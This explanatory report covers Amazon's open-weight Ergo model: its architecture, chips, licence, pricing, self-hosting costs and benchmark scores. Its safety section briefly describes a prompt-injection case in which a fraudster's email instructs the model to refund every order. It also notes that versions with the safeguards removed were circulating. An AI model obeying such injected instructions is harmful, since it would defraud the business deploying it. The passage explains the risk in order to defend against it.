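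| Place of use | Bedrock, plus a website for trying the models | Bedrock, Kiro or the customer's own hardware, as Millward reported |

Amazon's target customers have changed less than the rest of its strategy. An insurer or software company that might use Ergo could have used Nova 2 a year earlier, and Amazon was already designing services around such companies' data. Amazon had also presented every previous generation of its models as good value, so Ergo's appeal on price was not new.

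The purpose has changed more, mainly by narrowing. Amazon sold Nova as a family with a model for nearly every job. With Ergo, Amazon put its main effort into one large model and said in the launch post that it was designed "to excel at enterprise agent and software development work". Amazon still offers Nova for jobs such as answering the phone.

The clearest difference between Ergo and Amazon's earlier Nova models is that customers can keep Ergo's weights. They can adapt Ergo and run the result anywhere with enough hardware, whereas they could use an adapted Nova model only while they stayed with AWS. AWS had already been moving towards letting customers use Amazon models in more places. Forrester reported in 2025 that AWS was enthusiastically promoting AI Factories, which place AWS equipment inside a customer's own data centre. It expected them to appeal to healthcare and financial companies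 that didn't want to lose control by running their AI in the cloud. But AWS manages that equipment, so those customers still depend on AWS.

### The case for calling it a pivot

The word "pivot" is easier to defend if "business-first" refers to Amazon's priorities, since Amazon could have served businesses before without putting them first. In 2023 it assigned its language models to a group run by former Alexa executives, hoping the work would rescue a consumer product. When Prasad explained Nova a year later, his examples were television recaps and video advertisements. By the end of 2026, a cloud executive was in charge, Amazon no longer prioritized its image and video generators, and its most important new model was for programmers and office work.

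This describes the period from 2023 to 2026 reasonably well, but it is less convincing as an account of Ergo's launch, which showed customers the result of earlier decisions. Jassy had appointed DeSantis in December 2025, and Amazon was already phasing out the older models by July 2026.

There is also little sign that Amazon moved away from consumers to build Ergo. Canvas and Reel were products for businesses, which could use them to make advertisements, so cutting them back meant dropping one kind of business work in favour of another. In the October guide, Amazon still said it wanted its AI to be useful in customers' everyday lives, and it mentioned shopping and entertainment before applications for companies. This marketing language proves little about budgets, but a company that had just decided to put businesses first would have had an obvious reason to change the order.

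## How Ergo is built and runs on Amazon's chips

If Amazon built Ergo mainly to make agents faster and cheaper, its engineers should have favoured speed, even where that made the model somewhat less capable. If Amazon also wanted to sell computing, Ergo should run especially well on Amazon's own chips. Amazon has published enough about the model and the hardware to check both predictions at least roughly.

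### How the experts work

Ergo passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. The first, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second is a large block of parameters that processes the result. In an ordinary model, every token goes through the whole block. Ergo is a mixture of experts, meaning Amazon divided the block into many smaller ones, called experts, and added a small component called a router to choose among them.

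Xie and colleagues report that Ergo has 256 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert. When a token reaches a layer, the following happens:

1. The router calculates a score for each of the 256 experts, based on the numbers that represent the token at that point.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 248 do nothing for this token.
3. The eight selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results, counting the higher-scoring experts more heavily.
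4. The shared expert, which processes every token, adds its own result.

The token then moves to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

Suppose a smaller model has four experts and selects two, and its router gives them scores of 2.0, 0.1, 1.3 and −0.5. The router selects the first and third experts because they have the highest scores. A common formula turns those two scores into shares of 67% and 33%, so the layer's result is 0.67 times the first expert's output plus 0.33 times the third's.

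The router and the experts develop together during training, and how inputs are split among the experts may make little sense to a person. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to law and another to chess.

Each parameter that a token uses requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. With 55 billion active parameters, Ergo needs about 110 billion operations per token. A model that used all 1.1 trillion parameters for every token would need about 2.2 trillion, or 20 times as many. The eight selected experts are only 3% of the 256, but the active parameters are 5% of the total because every token also uses certain other parts, such as attention and the shared expert. Amazon's totals imply that these parts have about 21 billion parameters and that the eight selected experts have about 34 billion.

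The design reduces arithmetic but not storage, because the next token may need different experts and the computer has to keep all 1.1 trillion parameters ready. Raschka's *nemotron 3 ultra latent moe* describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as having 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active. That model needs about as much arithmetic per token as Ergo but half the storage. Amazon could have cut costs by choosing a smaller total too, but it presumably paid for the extra storage because a larger model can learn more.

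### A cautious design with one unusual choice

Xie and colleagues call Ergo's architecture "very conservative". They write that it uses none of the architectural ideas that appeared after DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and praise Amazon's researchers for focusing on training data instead. Caution made sense for a team less than a year old, because a failed training run for a model this large wastes a great deal of computing time, and a familiar design is less likely to fail.

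Amazon departed further from common practice with a small function inside each expert. Most open models use SwiGLU, but Ergo uses ReLU², which turns negative numbers into zero and squares positive ones, so −2 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 9. ReLU² avoids the extra set of parameters and extra round of multiplication that SwiGLU requires, and it is simple enough for a chip to combine with neighbouring steps. It also produces many zeros, which a chip can skip when multiplying.

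According to Xie and colleagues, ReLU² helps mostly by making the system run faster. It is therefore the clearest sign in the architecture that Amazon designed Ergo for speed. The mixture of experts is weaker evidence because most large open-weight models use one.

### Long inputs, but only text

Ergo can take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Ergo*. That is about ten novels, enough for an agent to hold the source code of a fairly large program, the design document for a new feature and a record of its own earlier steps. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026) gives the maximum output as 128,000 tokens, or a little more than one novel.

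Long inputs take a lot of memory and computation because attention requires the model to store numbers for each token at every layer and read them whenever it writes a new token. Ergo reduces this work by having three out of every four layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, while the fourth attends to all of them. *深拆 Amazon Ergo* (郑, 2026) counts 16 layers that read the full history, which implies 64 layers in total.

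Suppose an agent is correcting a line of code that uses a function defined 600,000 tokens earlier. The 48 short-range layers can handle the line's grammar and the code just above it, but only the 16 long-range layers can connect the line directly to the function's definition. The short-range layers have much less to store and read as a result. Ergo also uses grouped-query attention, in which several of a layer's parallel searches through earlier text share one set of stored numbers. Both techniques are common and reduce the memory that a long task needs.

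Ergo reads and writes only text, so it can't look at a screenshot, a diagram or a scanned invoice. A programmer could ask it to fix the code of a web page, but it couldn't see that a button was covering a paragraph unless another tool described the problem in words. Many office documents would also need conversion before Ergo could use them. This is a real gap in a model that Amazon is selling for office work, although it matters less for code, which is already text.

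### Why Hugging Face shows 598 billion parameters

Amazon says Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, but Amazon's Hugging Face page for the model shows 598 billion. The smaller figure probably comes from how the site counts compressed numbers.

TrustList reports that Amazon published the weights in three number formats. BF16 uses 16 bits for each parameter. The other two are compressed. MXFP4 uses only four bits per parameter, which allow 16 codes, and partly makes up for the lost precision by giving each block of 32 parameters a shared scale. For example, if a block's scale is 0.125, a parameter of 0.36 is 2.88 times the scale. The nearest value the format can represent is 3, so the computer stores the code for 3 and later reads the parameter as 0.375. Each scale takes eight bits, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per parameter.

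| Format | Bits per parameter | Size of the files |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 2.22 TB |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 1.17 TB |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 626 GB |

The BF16 files give the simplest check on Amazon's figure. At two bytes each, 2.22 trillion bytes hold about 1.11 trillion parameters.

The figure of 598 billion fits the MXFP4 files, and Hugging Face labels the model "mxfp4". Computers normally store data in whole bytes, so software packs two four-bit parameters into each byte. A website that counts stored items would then count each pair as one item. This is an inference, but the sizes allow a fairly strict test of it.

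A block of 32 packed parameters takes up 16 bytes, plus one for the scale, so the website would count 17 items for 17 bytes. Developers usually leave some sensitive parts of a model uncompressed, and each of those parameters is one item but takes up two bytes. The number of bytes should therefore exceed the number of items by the number of uncompressed parameters:

626 billion − 598 billion = 28 billion uncompressed parameters

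That leaves 570 billion items in packed blocks. Every 17 items represent 32 parameters, so the packed blocks hold about 1,073 billion parameters. Adding the other 28 billion gives 1.10 trillion, which matches Amazon's figure, so the two sizes almost certainly describe the same model.

Compression also affects who can run Ergo. A common type of server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. The MXFP8 version is slightly too big for this server, but the MXFP4 version fits, with room left for the numbers that attention stores. A large company could therefore run the MXFP4 version on one such server, so LeMagIT's warning that Ergo is hard to run on a customer's own premises applies mainly to smaller businesses.

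### Why memory speed limits text generation

A model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs* (vLLM, 2026) shows that four tokens normally take four passes through the model. In every pass, the chips have to fetch the active parameters from memory.

For Ergo in the MXFP4 format, the amount of data is about

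55 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 29 GB per token

Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on Bedrock. For one user, that implies reading about 12 TB of parameters from memory every second, or about 64 TB at the 2,200 tokens a second Amazon reports for its new chip system. The computation is less demanding, since 400 tokens a second requires about 44 trillion operations a second and a single modern AI chip can do more than a thousand trillion. Without faster memory, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

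These figures are rough. If every token uses most of the 28 billion uncompressed parameters, the chips have to read about 60 GB per token, twice the estimate above. Bedrock may also use a format other than MXFP4. But a provider can split the model across several chips that read their parts at the same time, so no single chip has to reach these speeds.

Speculative decoding reduces the amount of reading. A small, fast component predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts three, one pass produces three tokens, and the text is the same as the full model would have written alone. Code should suit this method because much of it is predictable. 郑 reports that a version called DSpark makes Ergo generate text nearly three times as fast. The gain varies with the task, and in vLLM's tests on other models it also depended on the drafting method and the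 number of tokens predicted at once.

Ergo saves fewer memory reads than the number of accepted tokens suggests, because each guessed token has its own selection of eight experts. Checking four guesses may require reading parameters from as many as 32 experts at each layer. The parts that every token uses need reading only once.

Providers face a similar trade-off between low prices and very high speed when they serve many customers together on the same hardware. If 100 people use Ergo at once and their tokens spread evenly over the experts, about 96% of the experts at each layer will be used, and the chips will read about 560 GB in each pass. That is under 6 GB per token, compared with 29 GB for a single user, which makes each token cheaper. But everyone waits while the chips read 19 times as much data.

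### Trainium3 and Trainium3SR

Bedrock runs Ergo on Trainium3, the generation of Amazon's AI chips before the new system. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that models of similar ability usually run at less than half of Ergo's 400 tokens a second. The figures accompanied Amazon's launch. The comparison also reflects both the model and the hardware, so it doesn't show how much the chip contributed. Xie and colleagues provide some independent evidence, writing that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in InferenceX, a benchmark for AI hardware.

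Trainium3SR is a system that adds a second kind of chip to Trainium3. Dotson explains that the chips divide the work into two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt. It can process many tokens at once, so each parameter the chips fetch is used for many tokens, and the main limit is arithmetic, which Trainium3 is good at. The new chip takes over for the second stage, called decode, when the model writes its answer token by token and memory speed becomes the limit.

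The new chip is faster at decode because it keeps data in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the chip itself. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which can move a lot of data at once but is separate from the processor, so the data has to travel between chips. According to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026), the memory in Trainium3SR is 58 times as fast.

Ergo's output becomes only about 5.5 times as fast, because generating each token involves more than reading memory. At 400 tokens a second, each token takes 2.5 milliseconds. Suppose reading memory takes 2.1 of those milliseconds, and communication between chips and other work take the remaining 0.4. Making the memory 58 times as fast cuts the first part to about 0.04 milliseconds but leaves the second unchanged, for a total of 0.44 milliseconds. That is just under 2,300 tokens a second, close to what Amazon reports. The true division of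 time may differ, but the example shows why even faster memory would add little speed.

An agent that writes 200,000 tokens over a long task would spend more than eight minutes writing at the standard speed and about a minute and a half at the higher one. The agent would still have to wait for searches and software tests, so the whole task would not finish 5.5 times as quickly.

Amazon calls the faster service Turbo mode. In December 2026 it was a preview open only to some customers, and Millward reported that Amazon would announce the price later. DeSantis said that AWS would add capacity in the new year. SRAM takes up much more space per bit than ordinary memory, so a system needs many chips to hold a model as large as Ergo, which could make Turbo mode expensive. Until Amazon sets a price, customers can't tell much from Turbo mode's speed about whether Ergo is good value, and most can expect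 the standard 400 tokens a second.

Amazon's next chip should help with both stages. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027 with ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, Ergo could write about 2,000 tokens a second on it without a separate SRAM chip. But computing performance would improve twice as much as memory bandwidth, so decode would remain the harder stage to speed up, and Amazon would still have a reason to build systems like Trainium3SR.

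### Which chips Amazon used for training

Reports disagree about what hardware Amazon used to train Ergo. Kelly (2026) writes in *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* that Amazon used Trainium3SR. Fortune reported that Amazon used a mix of AI chips, including Trainium, for post-training, the last stage of training.

The confusion may come from AWS's wording. According to Mzekandaba, AWS says it "co-designed and built" Ergo using Trainium3SR, and a reader could easily take "built" to mean "trained". But AWS also calls Trainium3SR an inference-focused chip, and Amazon's Chinese press release on PR Newswire, *亚马逊发布更快的AI推理芯片Trainium3SR* (2026), says the system speeds up inference. "Co-designed" more naturally means that the people working on the model and the chips planned them together, which would have been easier once DeSantis led both.

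Amazon could have used Trainium3SR for part of post-training, when a model is often trained on thousands of its own attempts at a task. A faster inference system would generate those attempts sooner. But Amazon's descriptions of the system don't support the broader claim that the company trained Ergo on Trainium3SR. Fortune's account is more plausible, and it leaves open which chips Amazon used for pre-training. Ergo is therefore good evidence that Trainium can run a large model quickly, but much weaker evidence that Amazon can train one without Nvidia.

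### Running Ergo outside AWS

Amazon did not restrict Ergo to its own hardware. It supplied packages for two programs, vLLM and SGLang, that work with chips from several makers. Ergo's conservative architecture probably made this easier, because the programs' developers had already written code for most of its parts.

On launch day, TechCrunch wondered how easy it would be to run Ergo elsewhere. By 3 December, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers that offered the model, including Bedrock. Several ran the MXFP4 version, and one of them, InferenceNet, charged slightly less than AWS. Featherless, another provider, accepted only 262,000 tokens at once, a quarter of the full context length. The listing had no speed measurements yet, so it doesn't show whether other companies can match Amazon's 400 tokens a second.

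Most of the features that make Ergo fast would help on any modern AI chip. Short-range attention, four-bit parameters and selecting eight experts all reduce the amount of data a chip has to read, on Nvidia's hardware as well as Amazon's. Amazon's own advantage comes from tuning the model for Trainium and, above all, from Turbo mode, which depends on a system that other cloud companies don't have.

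The design therefore supports the view that Amazon wanted a fast model for long tasks, as its executives told reporters before the keynote. According to Kelly, they called cost efficiency a key focus. It is harder to tell from the design whether Amazon wanted that speed mainly to make Ergo attractive or Trainium, because the same engineering does both.

Amazon may soon be able to profit from Ergo's use in other companies' data centres too. Xie and colleagues report that Jassy told investors Amazon would start selling Trainium3 chips to outside customers in 2027, instead of only renting them out through AWS. A bank that wanted to run Ergo in its own building could then buy Amazon's chips to do so.

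## What the licence and prices allow and charge for

Under Amazon's licence, a bank can install Ergo in its own data centre for free, but a large cloud company needs a written agreement with Amazon before it can sell access to the model. These terms are useful evidence of Amazon's aims, because the company had to decide which uses to allow for free.

### What anyone may do with Ergo

KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* summarises Amazon's published answers to common questions about the licence. A company may download, run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute Ergo and build it into commercial products without paying. It may do this on its own servers or another company's cloud.

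*Amazon Ergo: Was die Lizenz erlaubt* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that companies may sell the model, including versions they have changed. They have to include the licence with every copy but don't have to credit Amazon. For example, a consultancy could fine-tune Ergo on old banking software and sell the resulting weights to banks. The banks would receive Amazon's licence with the weights and have to follow it too.

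The licence forbids using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, and a persistent user can sometimes get a model to repeat it. The ban protects Amazon and whoever owns that text. But it also rules out one of the few ways customers could investigate what went into the model, which Vogels said healthcare and government customers wanted to know.

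An acceptable-use policy applies to every user, including those who run Ergo privately. Cornelißen describes most of its bans as usual, such as those on fraud and attacks on other people's computer systems. A company that uses Ergo for important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must test the system, have people oversee it and tell end users about it. Amazon does not intend Ergo for people under 18.

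Cornelißen found no rule in the licence on whether a company may use Ergo's answers to train another model, a common way to make a small, cheap model for one job. He also found no clause stating which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg.

A customer worried about continuity of supply should also check how the agreement can end. Neither Cornelißen nor KBY Technologies describes a termination clause. A company with the files on its own disks can physically keep running Ergo, but it still needs permission to do so.

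### The rule for companies that sell access

The main commercial restriction is in section 3 of the licence, which AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) quotes. It applies to a company that meets both of these conditions:

1. The company runs a "Model as a Service business". This means that it gives third parties access to models for inference or fine-tuning, and that those third parties control what goes in and receive what comes out.
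2. The company and its affiliates have combined gross revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

Such a company "must enter into a separate written agreement with Amazon" before it offers Ergo or a customised version of it.

The second condition counts all of a group's revenue, not just revenue from Ergo. A telephone company with sales of $5 billion would need an agreement to earn $50,000 a year from an Ergo service, while a specialist host that earned $15 million entirely from Ergo would not need one.

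The bank in the opening example can use Ergo internally despite its large revenue, because it isn't selling outsiders access to a model. Its programmers can use Ergo all day, and it can fine-tune the model on its own code.

A software firm can also use Ergo inside its own product for free, for example to read expense claims and flag odd ones in accounting software. The licence exempts companies that only use Ergo to "power features of the Licensee's own product or service". Cornelißen gives a support chat inside a company's software as another permitted use. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the firm also lets customers send Ergo any prompt they like from their own programs. Those customers would control the inputs and receive the outputs, so the firm would resemble a host.

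A cloud company that sells Ergo by the token is clearly a host, and needs Amazon's agreement if its group is over the limit. Without that agreement, it can probably still rent an empty server to a customer who installs Ergo themselves, because it is then selling computing rather than access to a model. Amazon also expressly allows customers to run Ergo on other clouds in its published answers.

### Whom the rule protects Amazon from

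Some rival models have much looser terms. AI Founders cites the writer Julien Simon, who points out that the licence for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has no revenue test. It also cites a comparison of licences, which found that the one for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, has a hosting condition only for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, 500 times Amazon's limit.

The difference from Nvidia makes commercial sense. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that might host Nemotron, so it can profit whichever one a customer chooses, whereas Amazon competes with those companies. Without the rule, Microsoft or Google could sell Ergo by the token for less than Bedrock charges, because they would have paid nothing to develop or license it.

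AI Founders argues that the limit exempts hobby-scale hosts but covers every provider big enough to compete with Bedrock for large corporate contracts. A small host whose revenue grew past $20 million would also need Amazon's consent, at about the time it became a serious competitor.

The rule is fairly strong evidence that Amazon released Ergo partly to sell computing, since it lets Amazon stop the largest rival clouds from undercutting Bedrock. But a rival cloud can still earn money by renting servers to customers who run Ergo themselves.

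Simon calls the rule "a revenue gate, not a ban", and other companies have begun to offer the model. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* lists six hosts besides Amazon within two days of the release. Its nine entries cover seven companies because Bedrock and InferenceNet each appear twice. AI Founders describes these six hosts as mostly smaller firms.

It is not publicly known whether any large host has signed an agreement with Amazon. If many sign for a modest fee, the rule will look like a way for Amazon to share in the income from Ergo. If none do, large customers who don't want to run Ergo themselves will have to treat it much like a closed Bedrock model.

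### What Bedrock charges

Bedrock's basic prices for Ergo are $1 per million tokens of input, $3 per million tokens of output, and $0.03 per million tokens of cached input, which is text the model has processed recently.

Cached input matters a great deal for agents, because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps to fix a bug in a program. At each step it sends an average of 50,000 tokens, including its instructions, the relevant code and everything it has done so far, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. The total is 3 million input tokens and 60,000 output tokens, but most of the input is repeated text. The provider can store the results of processing that text and charge much less when the agent sends it again.

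If 90% of the input is cached, the task costs the following on Bedrock:

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 300,000 | $1.00 | $0.300 |
| Cached input | 2,700,000 | $0.03 | $0.081 |
| Output | 60,000 | $3.00 | $0.180 |
| Total | 3,060,000 | | $0.561 |

Without caching, the same task would cost $3.18 instead of 56 cents. The task is invented, and the costs of real ones vary widely. Amazon reports an average of $1.41 per coding task in its internal test.

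Caching also changes which host is cheapest. Reka charges the same as Bedrock for new input and output, but $0.10 per million tokens for cached input. The example task would cost about 75 cents there, a third more than on Bedrock. It would cost about 50 cents on InferenceNet, which charges slightly less than Bedrock for everything. A buyer who compared only the prices for new input and output would miss most of this difference.

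Ergo is also cheap compared with Amazon's earlier models. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* lists Nova Premier, once the top of Amazon's range, at $2.50 for input and $12.50 for output, so Ergo's output costs less than a quarter as much. The small Nova 2 Lite costs $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, yet its output costs only 20% more than that lightweight model's. This fits the explanation that Amazon wanted to make work by agents cheaper, although the prices don't show whether AWS makes a profit on Ergo.

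The $1 and $3 prices are for Bedrock's global service, which may send a request to any AWS data centre where Ergo is available. Customers who want their data to stay in the United States pay 10% more, or about 62 cents for the example task. AWS has no equivalent option for Europe. A company can reach Ergo from Frankfurt or Zurich, but Cornelißen warns that AWS may process the request on another continent.

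AWS promises not to store prompts and answers or train models on them. This helps with confidentiality, but it doesn't satisfy contracts that require a company to process data inside the EU. A company with such a contract needs a host with European servers or a server of its own. The licence makes using a European host harder, because the large hosts most likely to have suitable European data centres need Amazon's agreement.

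### When running Ergo yourself is cheaper

A company that rents a server to run Ergo pays by the hour, however much or little it uses the model. On Bedrock it pays by the token. The break-even point is the amount of work at which the two bills are equal:

tokens per hour = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ Bedrock's price per token

The four-bit version of Ergo fits on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The rental company Massed Compute charged $3.62 an hour for one H200 in October 2026, according to *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). Eight would cost $28.96 an hour at that rate. A server that lets all eight exchange data quickly may cost more.

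Bedrock charges $3 per million output tokens, so if only output is counted, the company would have to generate 9.7 million tokens an hour, or about 2,700 a second, to match Bedrock's price. But the company also avoids Bedrock's charges for input. The average price of all tokens in the example task is about 18 cents per million, which puts the break-even point at 158 million tokens, or 52 tasks, an hour.

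The server would have to complete 52 tasks every hour of the week. If people gave it work for only 40 hours a week, it would need to finish about 217 tasks in each of those hours, roughly as many as 110 engineers would start at two an hour each. To keep up, it would have to write about 3,600 tokens a second.

There are few measurements of what one server can do with Ergo, but tests of similar models suggest that this would be difficult. For *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), aistack, a project of the Belgian research institute imec, gave 64 coding tasks to models on various machines. A server with eight B200 chips, which are newer than H200s, ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for 16 users at once and produced about 170 tokens a second in total. Even the round-the-clock break-even point in the Ergo example requires about 860 output tokens a second, roughly five times as many. Ergo's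 design may make it faster than GLM-5.2, and imec's tasks were different, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

*Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, by Gupta, reports a more direct test by the technical site ComputingForGeeks, which rented a server with eight H200s, ran Ergo on it and found that this cost about twice as much as Bedrock. This was only one test in the model's first days, and the cost of running Ergo this way may fall, since software for running a new model often improves quickly. Cornelißen notes that only a preliminary version of vLLM could run Ergo at that point.

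*Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes another company that had a similar experience with a DeepSeek model. The company paid $13,200 a month to rent four H200 chips, about double its Claude bill, and its setup couldn't match DeepSeek's own price for the model. At that rent, eight chips would cost about $36 an hour, and the break-even point for Ergo would rise to 64 tasks an hour.

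AWS has an advantage because it can lower the cost of each token by serving many customers at once. A single company may have only a few requests running at a time, and none at three in the morning.

Buying a server can lower the cost for a company that will keep it busy. Gupta prices a suitable server at $400,000 to $500,000. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $11 to $14 an hour, which lowers the break-even point to between 20 and 25 tasks an hour. But the company risks Ergo or the server becoming outdated long before the four years are over.

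These figures leave out some large costs. Someone has to install the model, update the software and fix it when it fails. A business that depends on Ergo may need a second server in case the first one breaks. A business that owns its servers also pays for electricity and cooling. One engineer who earns $150,000 a year and spends half their time on the system adds about $8.50 an hour, before benefits and office space.

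Most businesses would therefore need a reason besides price to run Ergo themselves. aistack reaches the same conclusion about coding models in general, and suggests that having data that can't leave the building is a better reason. A company worried about context exhaust, for example, would be paying the extra cost for privacy.

By the same calculation, if AWS doubled all its prices for Ergo, a rented server would still have to complete 26 of the example tasks every hour to be cheaper. So for a small or medium-sized customer, the six other hosts are a better safeguard against a price rise than the right to download the open weights. But the licence limits how large those hosts can grow without Amazon's agreement.

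### Who is responsible for safety after a download

When a customer uses Ergo through Bedrock, AWS can automatically check for signs of abuse, fix a fault in the model for everyone or close an account. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's server. Amazon can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the old one or make anyone install the new one.

As Millward reported, AWS holds customers who download, fine-tune or host Ergo responsible for evaluating and safeguarding their systems and for protecting the data that passes through them. If a shop lets Ergo read customers' emails and issue refunds, for example, a fraudster could email an instruction to refund every order from the past year. The shop has to test whether Ergo would follow the instruction. It should also limit the damage if Ergo does, perhaps by capping the refunds it can issue or requiring an employee to approve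 large ones.

A company that fine-tunes Ergo should repeat its tests afterwards, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests even when nobody intends it to.

According to Cornelißen, the licence also prohibits deliberately getting around the safeguards. KBY Technologies' account of Amazon's answers says customers may adjust safety behaviour for uses such as content moderation, where a model has to read abusive text in order to sort it, but may not intentionally circumvent safety alignment "that Amazon disabled". Nobody needs to get around a safeguard that is already off, so Amazon probably meant safeguards that it had enabled, which would agree with Cornelißen's reading.

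By 2 December, a day after the release, Cornelißen had found versions of Ergo on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed despite the ban. Using one breaches the licence, so a business has good reason to download the model only from Amazon's own page. The licence is unlikely to deter someone who plans to commit a crime with Ergo. KBY Technologies calls the clause "a statement of intent more than a control", since Amazon can't see what happens on a private server.

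How much a customer has to test depends partly on what Amazon tested before the release. The benchmarks in Amazon's launch post measure how well Ergo does useful work, such as writing software or automating office tasks. A high score doesn't show that Ergo will refuse to write malware or that it will ignore instructions hidden in an email.

Amazon states in its acceptable-use policy that it did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that count as high-risk under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, such as screening job applicants. Cornelißen concludes that a company that builds a high-risk system with Ergo bears the risk alone. This is a significant gap because Amazon sells Ergo for office work, and choosing whom to interview is an ordinary office task.

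KBY Technologies reports that Bedrock customers are under AWS's normal service terms instead of the open-weights licence. Those terms include an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims over what Amazon's models write. If Ergo gave a Bedrock customer code that closely matched someone else's copyrighted program, AWS might have to help with the resulting lawsuit. A company that runs its own copy of Ergo may not have the same protection.

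## How Ergo performs in tests

Amazon's launch post compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 tests of coding, science and office work. Amazon wrote three of the tests itself and ran most of the others, so the source of each score matters.

### Who ran the tests

The three tests that Amazon wrote make up FMR-Bench. Amazon took the tasks from its own businesses, "ranging from retail to chip design", and kept their data out of Ergo's training. FMR-Bench is internal to Amazon, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

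The other nine tests are public, but Amazon ran most of the models through them itself. Amazon therefore controlled details that can change a score, such as the time allowed for reasoning and the choice of harness, the software that passes an agent's commands to a computer and sends back the results. A good model can do badly in a harness that doesn't suit it.

Amazon copied the remaining scores from public leaderboards that other organisations run. These scores deserve the most trust because Amazon had no part in producing them. Only two of Ergo's own 12 scores are of this kind, both from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models.

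For many of the tests, Amazon reports pass@1, the percentage of tasks a model solves on its first attempt. If the tester runs each task several times, pass@1 is the average over all the attempts.

Two of the seven open-weight rivals, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, are Chinese. The French company Mistral makes Mistral Large 4, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called the most intelligent model from outside the US and China when it came out in October. The others are Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and a model called Beam. The closed models are Anthropic's Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and older Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and older GPT-5.5.

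The table compares Ergo with its strongest open-weight rival and the three newest closed models. A dagger marks a score from a public leaderboard, and Amazon produced the rest. Higher is better in every row. Briefcase-AA uses a chess-style rating instead of a score out of 100.

| Test | Type of work | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (FMR-Bench) | Coding | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
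| Ultra Long Horizon (FMR-Bench) | Coding | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| Code Quality (FMR-Bench) | Coding | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3† | 69.9† | 65.5† |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2† | 65.2† | 58.3 |
| ProgramBench | Coding | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 | 63.5† | 54.8 |
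| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| FrontierML | Machine learning | 24.5 | 29.6† | 57.5 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office work | 70.0† | 73.3† | 69.5† | 76.4† | 68.5† |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | Office work | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 | Office work | 1615† | 1672† | 1797† | 1783† | 1570† |

Amazon's full table includes Fable 5.2, but the charts at the top of the launch post do not. In those charts, Ergo ranks second on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA and fourth on Terminal-Bench Science. With Fable 5.2 included, it would rank third on the first two and fifth on Terminal-Bench Science.

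### First or second in coding

Amazon claims that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests, and first or second among all the open-weight models in the comparison. Both claims match Amazon's table, where Ergo comes first on four tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on the other three.

Three of Ergo's four first places are on Amazon's private tests. The fourth is on FrontierSWE v2, where it leads GLM 5.3 by only 1.3 points, and GLM's score came from someone else's run of the test. On ProgramBench, Ergo is less than a point behind Kimi.

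The gap is much wider on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere developed. An agent has to complete 66 tasks by typing commands into a computer, as a system administrator would. The tasks include fixing software, processing data and doing security work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a task counts as solved only if the result passes all the task's checks. Kimi's 17-point lead equals about 11 tasks, which is more than luck is likely to explain.

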